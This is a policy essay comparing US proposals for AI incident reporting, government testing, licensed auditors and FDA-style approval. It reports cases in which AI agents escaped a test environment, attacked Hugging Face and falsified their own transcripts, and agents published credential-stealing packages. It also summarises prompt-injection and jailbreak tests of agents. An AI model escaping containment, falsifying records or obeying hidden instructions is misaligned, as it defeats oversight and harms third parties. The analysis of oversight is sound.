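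Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than catastrophes. A body that waits for catastrophes will have almost no data, but a few hundred near misses could show which safeguards fail most often.

Companies have a reason not to disclose failures. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. In aviation, people who file reports are protected from sanctions, and LawAI suggests that European regulators could adopt something similar. Companies could also report in confidence to a body that has no power to penalise them.

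Short reporting deadlines don't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Under either House text, the reporting period would have started in September at the earliest, even if the tip had counted as a critical safety incident. For this reason, LawAI wants to require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures. That would probably lead to more reports than cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

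### The early-warning proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes acting when someone first discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, rather than waiting for an incident to be reported. It covers "dual-use" capabilities, which could seriously threaten security or public health but may also help defenders.

The design has three roles. Finders discover the capability, and they may be company staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers. A coordinator receives their reports, sorts them by urgency and sends them to defenders, the agencies and companies that can respond to the threat.

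Suppose a developer finds, during training, that a new model can detect and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which passes it to CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from hackers. CISA checks the claim and finds that the model can spot certain weaknesses in old systems. It then signs a contract for infrastructure operators to use the model to find and repair those weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

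The Federation proposes that Congress require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the House bills. Other developers could report voluntarily. Separate working groups would handle chemical, biological, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats, along with manipulation and loss of control. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would be reported to the President and the National Security Council.

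The Federation estimated that the coordinating office would need $8 million a year to process 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That budget is four times the Cruz–Warnock commission's annual budget but still very small for a federal office.

The memo proposed putting the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, because the bureau was already receiving company reports under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The memo warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new version of the proposal would need another legal basis, and the revocation is a good reason to put the reporting duty in a statute.

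The FRONTIER Act would create something like the Federation's coordinator but give it little contact with the defenders. Incident reports would be available only to Commerce staff with a "specific need to know" and to state attorneys general who opt in. Congress and the President would get an anonymised annual summary. The bill would let the Commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a model, but it sets up no regular channel for telling a water company, or a rival developer whose model has the same flaw, what to repair.

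The Federation wants an authority able to lower the threshold, perhaps to 10^25 operations, while under the July bill Commerce could only raise it. Ruling out a lower threshold looks like a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting system limited to the largest models could miss such a threat. LawAI proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, which would help with small models from large companies but not with models that anyone can download and modify.

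### The biosecurity board

In biology, the United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise the government on legitimate research whose results someone could misuse. The board has up to 25 voting members, mostly scientists and security experts. It cannot forbid an experiment or a publication.

The board's best-known case began in 2011. Two teams, one in the Netherlands and one led from Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked the board what to do. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods, the first time it had asked for such an omission.

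The journals held the papers while the argument continued. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this type of work, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. Officials could not find a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. In March, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of the Dutch one. Both papers were published with their methods by the end of June.

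The board therefore delayed the papers by several months but kept nothing in them secret. It had more effect on later research. In March 2012 the government began requiring its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven types of risky experiment. The board had been recommending systematic oversight since 2007, but the government didn't adopt a policy until the dispute over the flu papers prompted it to.

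The board saw the flu papers only after the teams had finished the experiments and other scientists knew the results. An AI body would be in a similar position if it first heard about a capability the week before release. The Federation's design has developers report what they find during development, which would give the body more time. The board's experience also suggests that a body should decide who may see restricted findings before it receives any.

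### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal hacking test and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By LawAI's account, the test involved about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on their own), and about 700 of them joined the attack. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and some falsified the transcripts of their own actions. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

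OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European Union's AI Office, so a standing American body could have helped more by acting on an earlier one. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. If OpenAI had noticed in time and told an American body, then before July that body could have warned other developers and asked OpenAI how it contained its agents. Without enforcement powers, it could not have made OpenAI change the test.

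The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident suggests that such warnings work. Matias and Zhang note that, once the incident was public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. One company's report led others to check their own records. A coordinator could routinely prompt such checks, including for incidents too obscure to make the news.

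Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to address this gap by adding language on containing models to the bill, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government that their models had discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings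 and were adding safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Neither deadline in the House bills would have applied, because nobody had stolen a model, lost control of one or suffered harm. The Federation designed its system for this situation. The finders came forward and a government agency responded, but there was no coordinator with settled rules. A standing body with its own cryptographers could have checked the companies' assurance about the threat and decided which banks, software maintainers and standards bodies to tell, and when.

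The NSA has the expertise for this but has a conflict of interest, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and may prefer that some weaknesses stay unrepaired. A civilian coordinator would at least argue for the defenders. But more people would then know about the weaknesses, which is a risk if they are serious.

### Objections

The accuracy of a body that forecasts disasters is hard to judge. Suppose it lists ten independent scenarios and gives each a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. If the estimates are right, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the scenarios will happen in a decade. If the true chance of each is 0.1 percent a year, that figure rises to 90 percent. A decade without any of these disasters would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, although the estimates differ tenfold. Successful warnings make accuracy even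 harder to judge, because a prevented disaster looks the same as a false alarm.

The body can partly address this problem by making forecasts about nearer events, which can soon be checked, such as whether any model will pass a particular hacking test within a year or how many near misses of a certain type developers will report. A good record on these forecasts would show that the body understands the technology, but would not confirm its estimate of the chance of 50 deaths. Warning thresholds are therefore easier to defend than published probabilities.

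Publishing scenarios is also risky because a detailed account of an attack could help an attacker. The usual reply is to publish the type of threat and the threshold but give the details only to defenders. The flu papers show how difficult that is without a channel for sharing those details. Secrecy also may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, restricting a finding mostly gives defenders time, and the value of the restriction depends on how much they repair before someone else makes the same discovery.

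The objection about everyday harm is harder to answer. A body focused on mass casualties may neglect fraud, bad medical advice and chatbots that harm children. An $8 million office takes little money, but senior officials and legislators have limited attention. The House definition of catastrophic risk would reinforce that focus. A faulty model that seriously injured 60 people in one incident could qualify, but one that injured one person in each of 60 incidents could not, however obvious the pattern. Defenders of the threshold can reply that other regulators already deal with ordinary injuries and deception, and that a narrow definition keeps the burden on a few large companies. That is a reasonable case for limiting emergency powers to catastrophes, but a weak one for limiting which incidents are reported, because the same failure of control that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police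 could do far more damage in another setting.

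## Testing AI systems: government laboratories and licensed auditors

A warning threshold is useful only if somebody with enough access runs the test properly. The tester could be a government laboratory, a private auditor licensed by the government, or a certifier that a developer signs up with in return for protection from lawsuits. All three arrangements let a developer sell a model before it has passed a test, so their value depends on who learns of a bad result and what those people can do about it.

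### The government laboratory

CAISI started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a narrower focus on national security. It tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, evaluates foreign models, and is the industry's main government contact for testing. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The June House draft uses the older name.

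American developers give CAISI access by agreement. The first agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, let the institute test major models before and after release. Taxpayers fund the testers, who report any fault directly to the developer. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

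That case was easy because OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws and fixing them cost little. The arrangement would come under more strain if CAISI found flaws that warranted holding back a profitable model for six months, since it cannot order a delay.

CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some tests measured ability, such as writing software and finding security holes, and others measured how easily an outsider could misuse the model. In one misuse test, testers gave an AI agent an ordinary task and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow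 the hidden instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole login details inside the simulation. In another, testers made openly malicious requests using a common technique for getting past safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

All of those models are now old, but the evaluation shows what a public laboratory can offer. A hospital choosing between models could have used the hijacking result, which no developer had reason to publish about its own product. But Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI's parent agency, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. A laboratory under a cabinet secretary who promotes American AI will find it easier to publish bad news about a Chinese model than about an American one.

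In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Informal reporting gives political staff an early look at test results and a chance to influence which ones the center publishes, even if it doesn't change the results.

### The June executive order

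Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, added a voluntary federal review of frontier models. Only a statute could create a fine for a company that takes part, gets a bad result and releases the model anyway.

Much of the order concerns software flaws that AI can find. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, it directs the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse, where developers and infrastructure operators would voluntarily help find flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. The clearinghouse is close to the coordinator that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, but it would deal with software flaws rather than dangerous abilities in general.

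The Federation wants the order strengthened. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it argues that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A voluntary review can produce evidence about developers who volunteer, but it is weakest on those most worth checking, who suspect a problem and would rather not have it confirmed.

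### Putting CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so a President could close or redirect it. Two efforts to put the center into law were under way in June 2026. The House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to do so, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The draft Great American AI Act included a similar section, which its sponsors took from the bipartisan Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

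The official text of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. Congress gave the center's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, and Britain started its own institute with £100 million in 2023. The center could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed. The draft would let the Commerce secretary pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary and would remove NIST's limit of 15 special appointments. Frontier developers pay far more, but the new pay limit would let the center compete with universities for staff.

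The draft gives the center's director 27 duties. They include testing American and foreign models, developing ways to label synthetic images, and keeping a list of occupations for which the country should train people. A director with a fixed budget could fulfill many of these duties without testing any new frontier models. The section would expire three years after enactment, so the center's legal basis would last less than one presidential term.

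A confidentiality clause would have a greater effect on what the testing achieves. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had provided, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. The reason for the clause is that companies will share more with a tester that cannot use the results against them. But a developer could argue that the clause covers any result the center obtained using access the developer had granted. If a court agreed, the center would need permission to publish faults it found in an American model through such access, even if it could freely publish the same faults in a Chinese model it had downloaded.

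The clause is also hard to reconcile with the center's duty, in the same section, to refer matters arising from private audits to the Attorney General. The sponsors avoided this conflict in July by dropping the center from their next bill.

### The licensed auditor

Under the second arrangement, the government checks the auditors, who check the companies. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out a version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that private firms could hire technical experts and update their methods faster than an agency could, while government decided what outcomes the firms had to secure. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea for AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers".

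LegiScan lists Republicans Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and Democrats Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte and Trahan rewrote their June audit scheme for the act, so summaries of "the bill" can give different thresholds depending on whether they describe the June text or the later one.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
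| Who must hire an independent verification organization (IVO) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the IVO judges | Whether the company follows its safety plan and the law, and whether its precautions are adequate | Whether the precautions are adequate |
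| Other required audits | None | A yearly check that the company follows its own plan, for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often the IVO reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Who gets the IVO's report first | CAISI's director | A new Commerce under secretary and the developer, at the same time |
| What the public sees | CAISI's summaries of findings across companies | A summary and a redacted copy of each report, within 30 days |

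Both texts define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the June draft, the developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year.

The July thresholds exempt many more companies from the IVO. Under the June draft, a developer with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would have been examined twice a year by a licensed auditor. Under the July bill, it would need only the yearly check, from an auditor without a licence. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an audit, but a poor one to how dangerous their models are. Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would not need even the yearly check, though it would still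 have to report critical safety incidents.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger on what the auditor examines. An IVO could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its assessment would cover models the developer uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was internal, so an auditor who looked only at products for sale would have missed it.

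### Getting a licence and keeping it

To get a licence, an applicant must send the under secretary a plan setting out the tests it will use as an IVO, how it will check that companies fix the problems it finds, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. The under secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular risks.

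An IVO loses its licence if its plan is misleading, if it stops following the plan, if its independence lapses or if technology makes its methods obsolete. It also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to be acceptably safe. The June draft had no exception to that last rule, so an IVO could have lost its licence even if it had found the fault and warned the company. The July bill excuses an IVO that identified the problem in its report and recommended an adequate repair that the company then failed to make. This is an improvement because it gives the auditor a strong reason to report problems in writing.

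The July bill's rules on financial conflicts of interest are less complete. For the yearly check, it forbids the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids the company to make payment depend on the result. It sets no such rules for the IVO, whose findings have greater consequences, but requires the under secretary to write conflict-of-interest regulations within 180 days. Those regulations could copy the two bans, but they could hardly remove the underlying problem that the company chooses its IVO and can switch to another later.

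*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the position of under secretary in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would have 180 days to finish three sets of regulations. The bill does not provide the $100 million included in the June draft, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

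Licensed audits would start slowly in any case, because companies would have a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the regulations took the full 180 days and the first licence another six months, the largest developers would have about two years from enactment to hire their auditors. The White House accord calls for its signatories to have an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, but each company chooses its own, and the auditor doesn't need a licence.

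### What happens after a bad report

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's test environment could let a model reach the internet. The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer on the same day, so the developer cannot soften the text first. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the under secretary a summary with that opinion attached, and publish the report with redactions.

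The company does not have to make the repair. The FRONTIER Act penalises a developer for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its actions, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. If the IVO concludes that the fault poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may then issue an emergency order. For lesser dangers, the scheme relies on embarrassment and the company's directors to prompt a repair.

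A company can be embarrassed only by findings that are published, and the bill limits publication. The company must publish the IVO's findings but need not publish the later opinion on whether its response was adequate, which a customer or investor would most want. It may also redact trade secrets and descriptions of its own safeguards. The under secretary can review a redaction if federal or state law officers complain that it is too broad, but journalists and researchers have no right to ask for a review. The bill also exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

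The standard the IVO applies to companies is easy to meet. Both House texts define acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing an incident that kills 1,000 people. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs safety rules, which puts the expected loss at about $1.3 billion. If the developer expected $50 billion in benefits, the model would still pass, even if a $10 million safeguard could have removed most of the danger. Under a better standard, the IVO would also check whether the company had left out any precaution that cost little compared with the risk it would have removed.

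The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A utility that lost its network to a model-assisted attack could not sue the auditor, even for wilful misconduct. Without some protection there might be no auditors, since no insurer would readily cover a small firm against a billion-dollar disaster. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and the bill relies only on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs careful.

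### Reactions and the November revision

People who work on AI auditing mostly preferred the July bill to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, had concerns about the June draft but called the July bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Jim Germer, writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), considered the bill a meaningful step but said that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen.

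Germer points out that an auditor who arrives every six months has to reconstruct decisions from whatever records the company kept. The bill requires companies to keep audit reports and supporting material for five years, but that rule does not oblige them to record, on the day, why an engineer switched off a monitor.

Auditors also learn a great deal from employees. The June draft protected AI workers from retaliation if they reported violations. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a breach of the new rules. Employees could report critical safety incidents through the confidential channel that the bill opens to the public, but they could not use it to report that a company was misleading its auditor.

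On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Until that text appears, the July version is the better guide to how the scheme would work, because a summary leaves out definitions and exceptions. The changes between June and July show that these details matter in audit law.

### Certification in return for legal protection

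The IVO scheme is mandatory for sufficiently large developers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to set safety and security standards and audit the developers that joined them. Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm caused by customers misusing their models.

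If a criminal used a certified model to break into a clinic's computers, for example, the clinic could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose its protection if it had behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Matthew Scherer suggested a similar exchange in 2016, in which a public agency would do the certifying.

Ball's main reason for private certifiers is that nobody yet knows what the right standards are. Several organisations could try different ones, and drop those that failed more easily than an agency could repeal a rule. The obvious danger is that developers will flock to whichever certifier asks least of them. He proposed several safeguards against this:

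- the government body licenses only organisations that are technically competent and independent of the industry;
- it audits each certifier periodically and decides whether to renew its licence;
- it can revoke the licence of a certifier that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's violations;
- the certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the legal protection with it.

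These safeguards should deter a certifier from being grossly lax. Developers would also have some reason to avoid a certifier with a poor reputation, because a certificate would be worth little in court if its issuer had lost its licence. The safeguards do less against a certifier that is slightly more lenient than its rivals each year, because officials would struggle to call any one step negligent.

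The scheme also depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. Few would join if courts rarely held them liable for what customers do, because the protection would be worth little. If courts held them liable often, nearly all would join, and the people who lost the right to sue would bear the losses from any mistake by the certifier. A developer that failed its audit could leave, keep selling and risk being sued. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer cannot leave, and the legal protection goes to the auditor.

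### What happens when companies pay their auditors

In both private schemes, the auditor depends for work on a company that wants a good report. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

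Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system lasting two years. The new system changed four things:

1. the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so the factory could not choose;
2. a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
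3. independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements;
4. in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories carried on as before. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new system, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors' character.

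The factories in the new system also polluted somewhat less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reductions came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish by closing a plant or cutting off its power. This suggests that honest reports changed behaviour because the regulator was ready to act on them. An AI auditor's report would probably change behaviour less if it went to an official who could intervene only in an imminent catastrophe.

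Studies of other industries support the same conclusion. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares Moody's with Standard & Poor's, which started charging bond issuers several years later. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. When Standard & Poor's also began charging them, its ratings rose and the gap closed. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, found that New York State garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars in emissions tests. This is evidence against the hope that a competitive market of verifiers will raise standards, because competitors try to give customers what they want, and these customers want to pass.

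None of the American proposals copies the two central features of the Gujarat system, random assignment of auditors and payment from a common fund. Under the White House accord, both House texts and Ball's plan, the company picks its own auditor. The House texts include something similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements, because officials could order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings. But officials would order one when they saw a need, whereas the Gujarat engineers checked at random, and the bills would let the original auditor carry it out. The threat of losing a licence is a crude version of pay for accuracy, because it punishes only disastrous errors.

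The problem would be worse in AI because the market would be much smaller than Gujarat's. If three IVOs shared six very large developers equally, each client would provide half of its auditor's income. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry, but a report would come after the habits had formed.

Congress could fix most of this with a short amendment. The June draft already let CAISI charge large developers a fee. A similar fee could pay the auditors, and the under secretary could assign them. Developers would object that an auditor needs months to learn their systems, and that changing auditors often would expose their secrets to more outsiders. Assignments lasting two or three years would answer much of that objection.

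Repeat checks would be harder to copy, because an IVO's main conclusion, that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, is a judgement on which two honest auditors could differ. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the two readings. Checkers could still recheck matters of fact, such as whether a model escapes a given test environment, how often it complies with a set of malicious requests, and whether the monitoring a company described was switched on.

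## Approval before release, on the model of medical devices

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model that an auditor had reported as unsafe, unless an emergency order blocked it. Premarket approval would remove that option by requiring a regulator's consent before any sale. Most proposals for premarket approval cite the FDA, often its regulation of drugs, but medical devices are a closer match because many contain software and manufacturers revise them after they go on sale. The FDA also has experience with AI, having allowed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices onto the market by July 2025, according to TechTarget.

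### How a device reaches the market

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages and tongue depressors, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including powered wheelchairs and most AI software that reads medical scans. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. A device's class and whether anything similar is already on sale largely determine what review it needs before sale.

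| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo classification | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, given the controls that the FDA sets for that kind of device |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials |

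Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the governing statute, the manufacturer compares its new device with an older one, called the predicate, that has the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the manufacturer has to show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough, without a trial on patients. Nearly all AI-enabled devices have come through this route.

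The De Novo route is for devices without a predicate. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorize IDx-DR, which checks photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes for diabetic eye disease so that a family doctor knows whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In the company's test on 900 patients at 10 clinics, IDx-DR correctly identified about 87 percent of the patients who had the disease and about 90 percent of those who did not. IDx-DR could then serve as a predicate, and a competing product, EyeArt, received 510(k) clearance two years later.

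A device cleared by similarity has to resemble its predicate, but after ten rounds of clearance the newest device may have little in common with the first, which may not have been tested very thoroughly. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) route because showing that two products are alike doesn't establish that either is safe. The FDA disagreed and kept the route.

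### Updating a device without a new application

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally has to apply again. That rule suits AI software less well than a wheelchair, because a company may want to retrain the software every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI at the end of 2024. Under that guidance, a plan should list the intended changes, describe how each will be made and tested, and assess their risks and benefits.

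Suppose a program marks possible tumours on chest scans and finds 90 percent of actual tumours. The plan might let the company retrain it on images from a new scanner if the new version still finds at least 90 percent of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. Only a version that passes can go straight to hospitals. If the company wanted the program to diagnose pneumonia as well, it would need a new application, because that would be a different use.

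The arrangement saves the FDA from reviewing every update but still limits what the company may change. It depends on the FDA and the company agreeing beforehand on what the software is for and which measurements matter.

### What recalls show about the system

One way to judge the FDA's review is to count recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a faulty product. For software, the correction may be an update.

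Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA judged most dangerous to health. About 71 percent involved devices cleared through 510(k), the lighter route, and 19 percent involved devices with full premarket approval. Because far more devices go through 510(k), these shares don't show which route has the higher recall rate. Dubin and colleagues (2021) calculated rates for devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017 and found that manufacturers had recalled roughly a tenth of the 510(k) devices and roughly a quarter of those with full approval.

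Recall rates by review route can't show whether stricter review makes devices worse or more testing prevents faults, because the routes handle different kinds of device. Pacemakers are inherently more dangerous than wheelchairs, and doctors and officials watch them more closely, so their faults are more likely both to matter and to be found. It would be better to compare similar devices that had more or less testing.

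Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum. They sorted the devices by whether the FDA's public summary reported a trial that followed new patients, a test on existing patient data, or no clinical validation.

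The researchers found recalls for 60 of the devices, or 6.3 percent. These devices had 182 recall events between them, and in 109 the fault was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, the researchers calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7.

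The link with company ownership was even stronger. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events, and their adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, covered 903 AI-enabled devices and also found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. The two samples must overlap heavily, so the second study is more a check on the method than new evidence. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the first study's figures.

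Neither study shows that testing would have prevented the recalls. A company that skips clinical validation may be careless in other ways, and a missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The first study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it could have missed many faults in AI products. Still, one would expect an association of this size if testing worked, and such tests cost fairly little to run on software that reads stored scans.

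Testing before sale would miss some faults. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review that found AI programs with strong results before sale often do worse in varied real clinics. For this reason, Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring licence would suit AI models at least as well, because people keep finding new ways to use and misuse them after release.

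### Proposals that borrow the model

Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) proposes an agency that would set standards for algorithms and sort them by how predictable and explainable they are. It would require disclosure for some algorithms and trials before sale only for the most dangerous. Tutt compares black-box algorithms to complex drugs because people can observe that both work without being able to explain how. He draws on the FDA's history as much as its procedures. The FDA gained its powers through a series of crises, against resistance each time, and Tutt hoped the country could learn from this without repeating the crises.

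Under Matthew Scherer's 2016 proposal, makers could choose whether to submit a system for certification, and uncertified systems could still be sold. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, everyone from its designer to its seller would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm however careful they had been.

If a delivery robot broke a pedestrian's leg because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, its maker would owe the full cost unless the robot was certified, in which case the maker would probably owe nothing. A maker expecting $10 million in such claims would pay up to $10 million for certification, so the courts would do much of the enforcement.

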